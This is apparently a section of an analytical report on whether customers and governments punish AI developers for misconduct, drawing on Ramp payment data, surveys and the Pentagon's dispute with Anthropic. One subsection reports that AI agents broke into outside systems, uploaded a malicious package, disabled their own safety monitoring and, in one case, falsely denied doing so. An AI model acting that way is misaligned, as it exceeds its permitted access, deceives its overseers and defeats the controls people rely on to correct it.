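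IBM's survey is more relevant because it covered vendors as well as models. It found that 71% of executives would find it difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model today. Among those who had switched or tried to in the past two years, 75% said it was difficult. Replacing a core model would require major changes or a complete rebuild for 57%, and 56% would need at least six months to move their core AI systems to another vendor. IBM sells products that promise customers more control over their AI, so it benefits if executives worry about being locked in. Still, the 75% figure comes from people who had switched or tried to, and VentureBeat's results support the same conclusion.

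A company might stay with a supplier it dislikes because it may not recover the cost of switching. Suppose that replacing a model would take four engineers six weeks, at $4,000 a week each, or $96,000 in total. If a rival's better model would save the company $20,000 a month, the switch would pay for itself in about five months. But on OpenRouter the leading model has typically kept its lead for only a few months, so the rival may no longer be ahead by then. If the rival's model is no better than the current one, the company's only reason to spend the $96,000 would be its objection to the supplier.

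These costs protect any supplier whose model a company has built into its systems, even if that model ranks tenth. In the shield formula, they move b (the usual effect of misconduct) toward zero and leave d unchanged. A past lead can still help indirectly, because customers may have built software around a model when it ranked first. Wang and colleagues found that many OpenAI customers were still using its older models because these "work well enough". A researcher who looked only at current rankings would miss this protection.

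Switching costs also vary over time. A company that has to rework an application anyway, because its supplier is retiring the old model, can move to a competitor at little extra cost. A scandal should therefore lose a developer more business if it breaks just before customers have to upgrade. Researchers could test this using model retirement dates, which are usually public.

### Moving work without cancelling

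The payment records of American businesses suggest that switching suppliers is much easier. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payments, concluded that AI companies have "minimal switching costs". It also noted that customers had turned against OpenAI or Anthropic over policy stances, product updates and billing changes, but it didn't estimate how much each mattered.

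The overlap is larger than 52% makes it sound. In April 2026, 34.4% of the businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. If x is the percentage that paid at least one of them, and 52% of those paid both, then

34.4 + 32.3 − 0.52x = x

which makes x about 44% and the share paying both about 23%. So roughly two thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. That leaves only about 34% who paid Anthropic without paying OpenAI, fewer than the 43% who had supposedly switched. Some of the switchers must have come from a different supplier, or kept paying the one they had "left".

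IBM and Ramp can both be right, because IBM asked large organizations about their main supplier, while Ramp counts any business that pays, even for a few chatbot subscriptions. A company whose marketing team can start using Claude the same day may need six months to move its fraud detection system to another supplier.

A company that pays several AI suppliers (multihoming) can punish one heavily without leaving it, and adoption counts would miss this. Suppose a company spends $8,000 a month with OpenAI and $2,000 with Anthropic, then moves half of its OpenAI work to Claude at the same price after a scandal. OpenAI's monthly income from the company falls to $4,000, but adoption counts don't change because the company still pays both suppliers. They wouldn't change even if the company kept only a single $20 OpenAI subscription.

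Total spending would reveal the shift, but not which supplier a company depends on. A company testing Claude might spend heavily on it for a month and still run its important agents on OpenAI's platform. Marshall reports that in VentureBeat's August survey, 69% of companies using OpenAI's agent platform made it their main one, compared with 38% of those using Anthropic's.

A company that pays two suppliers can still find it hard to move work between them. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies they surveyed were using or testing three or more model families, but often for different jobs. OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic led in software development. A company that uses ChatGPT for support and Claude for coding would need weeks of work to move support to Claude.

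When IBM asked what had led companies to use several AI vendors, separate decisions by different departments ranked first and deliberately spreading risk ranked last. In the same survey, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% cost increase to keep several vendors if it gave them more strategic freedom. That is a stated preference, and fewer may accept the increase when they have to pay it.

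### What buyers do in place of leaving

The most visible reaction to the summer's break-ins was to give AI agents less freedom. In VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents said they let the agents change live systems without human review in some cases, or planned to within a year. In August that share was 56%, according to Plumb. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

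The timing fits a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but the survey had no question about why companies had become more cautious. Many had seen AI products fail in front of their own customers, which could explain the caution on its own. The July and August respondents were also different people, all self-selected. However, the drop was just as clear among those who made the final purchasing decisions, from 88% to 61%.

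Use of OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% between the same two surveys. Part of that rise may come from the change in respondents, but a boycott still seems unlikely. Companies seem to have trusted agents less while relying more on OpenAI to check them.

Banks reacted similarly. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that banks were tightening controls around their own agents. The measures include closer monitoring and kill switches, which shut an agent down, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (2026). The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) adds that some banks were already working on ways to stop outside agents from making unauthorized transactions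 in customers' accounts.

Security advisers give much the same advice in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), urging companies to list every agent they run, limit what each can reach and keep logs of what it does. The advisers sell such services, so they have a reason to prefer this advice to recommending a change of supplier. But changing supplier might not have helped much, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar incidents. Many of the incidents also happened in security tests quite unlike ordinary business use, some with the usual safeguards deliberately reduced.

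These controls shift much of the cost of misconduct from developers to their customers, who pay for the monitoring and the staff to review it. Developers also lose some revenue, because agents that have to wait for approval do less work and use fewer tokens. But when a bank restricts all its agents, the developer that caused the alarm is penalized no more than its competitors.

A company can also respond by buying less capability. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering firm QBurst, told Business Standard that most companies should use cheaper and less capable models for now, partly because he thinks the capability of the most powerful models conflicts with their alignment. If many buyers agreed, misconduct anywhere in the industry would hurt the top-ranked developers most, so a high ranking would be a liability and d would be below zero.

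Some companies prepare to leave their AI suppliers but stay with them. Sri Lanka Telecom's head of AI told IBM that the company built a gateway between its applications and the models after repeated changes by its suppliers forced it to rework its software. It also keeps two cloud providers so that it can switch if necessary. It cited disruption and cost, but the same preparations would make it cheaper to leave a supplier over misconduct.

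Contracts can also give buyers some protection. IBM advises finance chiefs to insist on enforceable rights to take their data elsewhere and on guaranteed help when they leave a supplier. A buyer can also ask for prompt notice of incidents and for an indemnity, a promise that the supplier will cover certain losses or legal claims. The notice and the indemnity both depend on how the contract defines an incident. Notice clauses commonly cover breaches of the customer's own data. Such a clause wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell its customers that its agents had taken over a German wiki page.

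## Did businesses change suppliers after the incidents of 2026?

Few American businesses seem to have dropped OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents of 2026. Anthropic gained business customers all year, OpenAI roughly held steady from May onward, and SpaceXAI had the biggest gain of the three in October. The best evidence is Ramp's monthly index of business payments for AI. Analysts relied on such spending data because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed its finances (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). But Ramp changed its counting method in June, which undermines the most quoted finding of the spring.

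### What the index counts

Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product by card, invoice or bank transfer. Ramp identifies the seller from merchant names and the items on receipts. A bakery with one $20 subscription counts as much as a bank that spends millions. Taken literally, the rule would count a firm that pays for a year in advance only in the month it pays.

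The index misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and contracts that companies pay for outside Ramp. This matters most for Google, which includes Gemini in its Workspace office software at no extra charge. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that only 4.7% of businesses paid Google for AI in February. A firm that cancelled ChatGPT in protest and switched to the Gemini it already had would appear in the index to have stopped paying for AI.

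Other measures of adoption give very different numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's September figure, 55.9% of businesses, with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) criticizes the US Census Bureau's estimate for staying between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. For this section, the level of adoption matters less than whether it changed after an incident.

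Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. Ramp describes them as "high-growth" and "tech-forward", and they are larger than most American firms, though less than 10% are software startups. Among them, 80% of venture-backed businesses paid for AI in March, compared with 64% of those owned by private equity and 45% of the rest, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* Technical firms probably hear about AI scandals sooner than others and can switch more easily, but they may also care more about having the best model. The index could therefore either exaggerate or understate the reaction of American business.

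The sample also grew quickly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) put it at more than 50,000 businesses in May, and Ramp reported more than 70,000 in June and more than 85,000 in October. New Ramp customers can change a developer's share even if no business switches suppliers. Suppose 39.5% of 70,000 businesses pay OpenAI, and none of the 70,000 starts or stops paying it. If 15,000 more businesses join the sample and 46% of those pay OpenAI, its share rises to 40.6%, which would account for its whole gain between May and October.

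### The year month by month

The table shows the percentage of businesses that paid each developer. Some entries are calculated from a published monthly change and the share for the month before or after: OpenAI's share in February, both shares for April under the new method, and SpaceXAI's share in June. A dash means there is no figure.

| Month (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Incidents and releases |
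|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 35.9% | 19.5% | – | Outcry over Grok's sexualised images |
| February | 34.4% | 24.4% | Under 2% | Claude 4.6; OpenAI's Pentagon deal at the end of the month |
| March | 35.2% | 30.6% | – | ChatGPT boycott; Pentagon designates Anthropic a security risk |
| April (old method) | 32.3% | 34.4% | – | Claude outages and usage limits |
| April (new method) | 39.6% | 38.5% | – | |
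| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | – | GPT-5.5 on sale by the middle of the month |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 3.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 on sale |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 4.0% | News of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in; Anthropic's first disclosure; Claude Fable 5 |
| August | 39.5% | 43.5% | 3.5% | Meta's disclosure; Grok 4.6; price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | 4.1% | Google's disclosure; OpenAI's wiki incident; GPT-6 Astra |
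| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 6.3% | More OpenAI disclosures; Claude Haiku 5.5 and a 90% price cut |

The two rows for April show the same month measured by the old and new methods. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced the new method, which is meant to capture more of what large companies spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. The new method raised OpenAI's share for April by about seven points and Anthropic's by about four. Comparing April's old figure with May's new one would therefore make OpenAI's share seem to jump in May.

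The change in method also affects a story that many outlets carried. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April, which was correct under the old method. Under the new method, OpenAI was still about one point ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it in May.

Some revisions are smaller. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put OpenAI at 39.8% for August, a gain of 0.09 points, but Ramp later lowered the figure to 39.5%. Monthly changes of a few tenths of a point therefore mean very little.

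### The Pentagon dispute

OpenAI's Pentagon deal can explain very little of the change in February, because OpenAI announced it in the last days of the month, after nearly all of that month's payments. Anthropic gained 4.9 points in February, its largest monthly gain until then. OpenAI lost 1.5 points, the largest monthly loss Ramp had recorded for any AI model company.

OpenAI's share fell little, if at all, in March, the first full month after the deal. The table shows it rising from 34.4% to 35.2%. But in its commentary for March, Ramp puts the February gap between the two companies at 11 points, which would place OpenAI at about 35.4% in February and mean its share was almost unchanged in March. Consumers were still deleting ChatGPT unusually often in March.

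Anthropic gained a record 6.3 points in March, reaching 30.6%. If it had only repeated February's gain, it would have reached 29.3%, so the dispute might have added 1.3 points. But its growth was already speeding up, from 2.8 points in January to 4.9 in February. If the monthly gain had risen by the same amount again, Anthropic would have reached 31.4% without any dispute. The dispute added more than 1.3 points only if Anthropic's growth would otherwise have slowed.

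OpenAI's fall of 2.9 points in April looks more like punishment, since businesses may need a billing cycle or two to leave. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that about 4% of each company's business customers cancelled in a month, which for OpenAI meant about 1.4 points. Even if OpenAI had signed up no businesses in April, cancellations at that rate would explain only half the fall, so on the old figures, cancellations must have at least doubled.

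That conclusion probably depends on the old method. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) draws on the index as it stood in October. It describes OpenAI's share as rising through most of 2025 and then levelling off, which seems inconsistent with a sharp drop in April. The old method may have stopped counting some customers as they moved from card subscriptions to large contracts. If so, some of the companies that appeared to leave OpenAI were buying more from it.

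The government also tried to punish Anthropic in March, when the Pentagon formally designated it a security risk, but a judge temporarily blocked the designation. Ramp concluded that businesses "shrugged it off". Adoption figures show only the net change, so some defense contractors may have left while other firms joined in sympathy.

### Conduct or coding tools?

Ramp partly credited Anthropic's image for the demand for Claude. In its report on February, it argued that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex were roughly comparable, and that Codex was cheaper and arguably better on certain benchmarks. Demand for Claude grew despite this, and even though Anthropic was limiting how much customers could use it because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them all. Ramp suggested that Claude had become "cool", and noted that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz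 had started using it after the backlash against OpenAI.

The best evidence in that report comes from businesses buying AI for the first time, whose choices lock-in can't explain. Anthropic won about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for these buyers, a reversal of the pattern in 2025. But the figure predates most of the backlash. If it covers February, most of these buyers chose Claude before OpenAI had signed anything with the Pentagon. Anthropic may already have had a good reputation among them, perhaps partly for responsible conduct.

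Businesses that added Claude mostly kept ChatGPT. In January, 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, and the two companies had nearly identical cancellation rates. The share of all businesses paying both had doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%. Anthropic's gains that winter therefore did not come mainly from customers who were angry with OpenAI.

The pattern across industries suggests that demand for coding tools drew businesses to Anthropic. In March, Anthropic led OpenAI by 63% to 54% in the information sector, which includes software, by 52% to 46% in finance, and by 47% to 44% in professional services. OpenAI led in every other sector. People who write software have the most use for Claude Code, but they also read more news about AI companies than builders or restaurant owners do, so an ethical boycott might have started in the same sectors.

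Coding tools and early popularity with engineers probably explain most of Anthropic's spring growth, and the dispute probably added a point or so at most. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) introduced a dataset in November that divides AI spending by department, which Ramp could use to test this more directly. Engineering accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October. If the same records go back to March, they would show whether marketing and personnel departments, which have little use for a coding agent, also moved money to Anthropic after the Pentagon deal.

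A lapse in quality did Anthropic no visible harm either. According to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Claude's users had frequent outages, tight limits and increasingly disappointing results in the weeks before mid-May. Anthropic's business adoption still rose 3.8 points in April under the old method. The businesses that signed up anyway presumably got something they valued, and they might have overlooked bad conduct for the same reason.

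### The agent incidents

From July to October, four leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into systems without permission or had otherwise escaped control. OpenAI published the most cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal in June.

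On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

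Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions in those four cases.

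Meta confirmed a similar break-in during testing, which CNN reported in August. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

Customers can react only to incidents they know about, so any test has to use the date of disclosure. OpenAI's adoption share in May and June doesn't show how customers felt about incidents they hadn't been told about.

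The proportion of businesses paying each of the two leading suppliers rose after the disclosures began. Between July and October, OpenAI's went from 39.7% to 40.6% and Anthropic's from 43.5% to 44.8%. But OpenAI's figure was flat in October, while the proportion of businesses paying for any AI rose from 55.9% to 56.8%. Among businesses that pay for AI, OpenAI's share therefore fell from about 72.6% to 71.5%. If OpenAI had kept pace with the market, about 41.2% of all businesses would have paid it in October, 0.6 or 0.7 points more than did. The month's bad news may have caused some of that shortfall, but so may rivals' cheaper models.

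### No clean rival

The four disclosures make it hard to tell whether customers who stayed with a developer had forgiven it or lacked an alternative. A security chief who wanted to drop OpenAI for breaking into Hugging Face would have found that Anthropic, Google and Meta had each admitted something similar. The incidents differed, and OpenAI had more of them, but a buyer could reasonably treat them as a problem with AI agents in general.

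Other parts of Ramp's data offer a rough check on whether angry buyers left the four companies altogether. The share of businesses paying for any AI kept rising. The French developer Mistral, an obvious alternative for businesses avoiding the American companies, stayed at 0.2% from August to September, and China's DeepSeek rose from 0.2% to 0.3%.

Businesses could also move away from a developer by using platforms that offer many companies' models, including openly downloadable ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of AI-buying businesses using such platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about a quarter of a point a month. It reached 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August, so growth was about the same after the news as before. These customers were not leaving the big developers either, since 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic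 in June.

Ramp's updated data show no drop in spending among the heaviest AI buyers right after the first disclosures. Ramp had first reported that the top 1% cut their median monthly spending per employee by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. A cut would have fit the surveys in which companies gave agents less freedom, but Ramp offered more ordinary explanations, such as engineers' vacations and falling prices. As more transactions came in, the August figure rose to $8,568.

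### Moving work away from OpenAI

Ramp's separate dataset on tokens is a better guide to whether businesses moved work without cancelling. It covers customers who use Ramp's tool for managing token spending. In the four weeks to 23 October, OpenAI's share of their token spending fell from 44.2% to 35.1%, while Anthropic's rose from 51.3% to 60.5%. Those weeks included the news about disabled monitoring and the cancellation of a new version of Astra. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, linked the cancellation to OpenAI's security problems.

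Most of that loss came from lower prices. OpenAI's share of tokens used fell by only three points, from 40.2% to 37.2%. If relative prices had stayed the same, its share of spending would also have fallen by about three points instead of nine. Total token use grew by 37.1% in those four weeks, so businesses used about 27% more OpenAI tokens than before, though they paid about 14% less for them. They used about 46% more Anthropic tokens.

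OpenAI's three-point loss of share may not last, and a comparison of two weeks is not enough to show a boycott. Kharazian reports that over all of October, token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and by 0.5% at Anthropic, the opposite of the weekly pattern. Customers trying GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, could have inflated OpenAI's share in the earlier week. Ramp also warns that customers who use this tool are not representative of all its AI spending.

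### SpaceXAI's rise

SpaceXAI was growing quickly nine months after the outcry over Grok's sexualised images. In October, 6.3% of the 85,000 businesses in Ramp's sample paid the company, up 2.2 points in a month, or about 1,900 more businesses. Kharazian calls it the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data.

The share of businesses paying xAI also rose in July 2025, the month of Grok's antisemitic posts, from 0.6% to 1.5% (Ramp, 2025). The release of Grok 4 probably explains that rise better than the posts do. The share was still below 2% in February 2026, so growth had almost stalled for half a year. Most of that time was before the image scandal, so the scandal can't have started the stall, though it might have prolonged it.

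Kharazian attributes the rise to SpaceXAI's large supply of computing power, a popular personal agent called Grokbot, and a coding product that competes with Claude Code. The coding explanation is plausible, since engineers do most of the spending and Anthropic also grew through coding. A company buying a tool for its programmers may also see a scandal about pictures on X as irrelevant to the purchase, just as people in the decoupling experiments saw a baseball player's taxes as irrelevant to his performance.

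The token data give this explanation little support so far. Between late September and late October, SpaceXAI's share of token spending fell from 2.5% to 2.2%, and its share of tokens fell from 1.6% to 1.5%. Coding agents use many tokens, so an influx of programmers should have raised both shares. Perhaps the new customers bought subscriptions, which may not appear in those figures, or were only trying the product. They may also have come for Grokbot and not write software.

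A change in record-keeping could also produce a jump. Ramp identifies sellers partly from merchant names, and SpaceXAI was changing its name again that month. Ramp also reads the items on receipts, which should catch most errors. Data on spending by department would help identify the cause, because a better coding product should increase spending by engineering teams first.

SpaceXAI's case is hard to interpret as evidence on whether high rankings protect developers, because the company grew without leading them. Grok was fourth in Arena's April table. Businesses evidently didn't shun the company, but its share is still about a seventh of Anthropic's, and nobody knows what it would be without the scandals. Some large companies may have ruled it out at the review stage, which payment records can't show.

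### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue, roughly its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was "rapidly growing". The flat period began just as the bad news piled up, but the timing alone does not show that customers left because of it.

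The apparent $20 billion drop in OpenAI's annualized revenue was a difference in accounting. In September many outlets reported a figure of $70 billion, but sources later told Axios that it had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

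Falling prices could flatten revenue without any customer leaving. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. After two such months, prices would be 38% lower, and customers would have to use 60% more tokens to keep token revenue steady. ChatGPT subscription prices don't follow token prices, so this applies to only part of OpenAI's income.

Competition was pushing prices down. In October, Kharazian (2026) warned in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that good, cheap models threatened the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Two days later, Rike and Buchanan reported that Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 5.5 and cut prices by 90% to match Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. Businesses told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the default for their staff.

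Even the best model had trouble selling at a high price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls Claude Fable 5 the best-performing model at its launch in July. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. If most customers won't pay double for a more capable model, they probably won't overlook very serious misconduct to get one either.

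In Ramp's data, spending on Anthropic's tokens grew more slowly in October than spending on OpenAI's, although OpenAI had the worse press. This also counts against the idea that customers were reacting against OpenAI in particular. Growth slowed at both companies, which suggests a common cause, and prices are the obvious candidate.

The incidents may also have cost OpenAI sales of a new model, regardless of whether customers disapproved of its conduct. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. It had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards.

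### How big an exodus could the index miss?

If OpenAI still loses about 4% of its business customers in a normal month, that is about 1.6 points of its 40.6% share. If a scandal raised cancellations by a quarter for one month, OpenAI would lose an extra 0.4 points, or about 350 businesses in the sample. Ramp revises its figures by nearly that much, so nobody could confidently detect the loss. If cancellations doubled, OpenAI would lose an extra 1.6 points, which should be visible unless a surge of new customers offset it. From May to October, its share never fell by more than a few tenths of a point in a month.

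Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If twenty of them moved their work from OpenAI to Anthropic after a break-in, OpenAI could lose a lot of revenue while the adoption shares hardly changed.

The index also can't show why businesses cancelled. Someone would have to ask them, or compare industries that have more reason to worry about security with those that have less. Hospitals and banks have more to fear from an agent that breaks into computers than construction firms do. If OpenAI's cancellations rose in health care and finance after July but not in construction, security would be a likely reason. Ramp sorts its customers by industry and can see who stopped paying, so it could make that comparison.

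It would still be hard to measure whether a high ranking helped developers keep customers. The four developers that disclosed break-ins all make leading models, and Ramp publishes no adoption share for Meta. So far, Ramp's index includes no developer that had an equally bad incident but makes a mediocre model.

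## Do governments punish misconduct when they buy AI?

The US government made two deals for Grok within three months of its antisemitic posts. In 2026 the government tried to exclude Anthropic from federal work after a dispute over safety limits. Unlike most customers, governments can ban or regulate a product as well as stop buying it, and they can press other companies to drop the supplier.

### Grok's federal deals

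xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler on 8 July 2025. Six days later, on 14 July, the Pentagon announced awards to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million, and said that buying commercial models would speed up the military's use of AI. Officials had almost certainly chosen xAI before the posts, so the award shows only that the posts didn't make them withdraw or delay it.

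Civilian officials did hesitate. Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, had planned to offer them Grok but dropped the plan after the posts. Later that month, Wired described an email in which a GSA official told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the list. On 25 September, GSA announced that each agency could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents, and argued that wide access to advanced models would make government more efficient. The scandal seems to have delayed xAI's government deal, but only by a few weeks.

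xAI made almost no money from the 42-cent agreement. It benefited instead by getting federal employees used to Grok before the price could rise in 2027.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2025 to ask how xAI had won its award. She raised Grok's offensive and false answers and the advantage Elon Musk might have gained from working in the government. The campaign group Public Citizen and more than 30 others had already asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They argued that Grok did not meet the administration's own requirement that federal AI be truthful and neutral.

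The image scandal of January 2026 didn't slow the Pentagon either. On 12 January, while several countries were investigating Grok, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add it to GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. In early February, campaigners asked the budget office to suspend Grok. Later that month, Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose. It is less clear how much civilian agencies have used Grok since then, because the 42-cent agreement doesn't oblige any of them to adopt it.

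### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had a much longer record with the military. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

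In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei defended these partly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

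Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic didn't give in within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. But they suggest that the Pentagon wanted the model badly, and that this made officials less willing to accept a refusal.

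President Trump's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

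### What the designation does

Two laws authorize the designation. One lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as the computers the military uses for intelligence, command and weapons. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency exclude a supplier that could compromise the agency's technology. A designated company can't sell to the Pentagon for the covered systems, directly or through a contractor.

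Hegseth's announcement went much further. Taken literally, it would have stopped a firm that makes army boots from using Claude to answer emails from civilian customers. Lin found that the first law gave him no power to order such a boycott.

The measures had already worried customers by the time Lin suspended them on 26 March. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue, if the measures took full effect. Anthropic had an interest in giving a large estimate. Outside government, businesses kept signing up for Claude that spring.

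### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route of appeal. In the California case, Lin ruled on 27 August for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic couldn't access Claude once the military had installed it. The government's remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them in public.

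The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

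The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law describes someone who would sabotage a system, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully controlling something, for any reason, so the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes both opinions. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

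On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, noting that it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal against Lin's ruling.

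Huamani reports that, for now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Other agencies may use Claude but don't have to. The courts had left Anthropic in much the same position in April. MeriTalk explained then that defense contractors couldn't use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

### Why penalize a refusal?

The Pentagon's supporters see the dispute as a question of who controls the military. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, argues that a company can decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument is serious because a commander may not have time to renegotiate a contract during a war. It justifies choosing another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon also needed to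 label Anthropic a security risk, particularly when Amodei had offered to help with the handover.

The government said it blacklisted Anthropic because it distrusted the company. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a buyer who doesn't trust a model can simply stop buying it. In psychologists' terms, Hegseth trusted Anthropic's ability but came to doubt its integrity, or at least its willingness to do what he wanted.

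Lin's explanation, retaliation for public criticism, fits the timing better. The two limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security risk, and the first threat of a designation came only after newspapers covered the dispute. If Sam Altman was right that OpenAI's contract contained the same core limits, the Pentagon was willing to accept them, which also supports Lin's explanation. But the contracts may have differed in who decides whether a use violates the limits, which matters a great deal to a military customer.

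Developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to limit military use, or at least not to defend their limits in public. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Small developers could be the most deterred, because they can't afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts.

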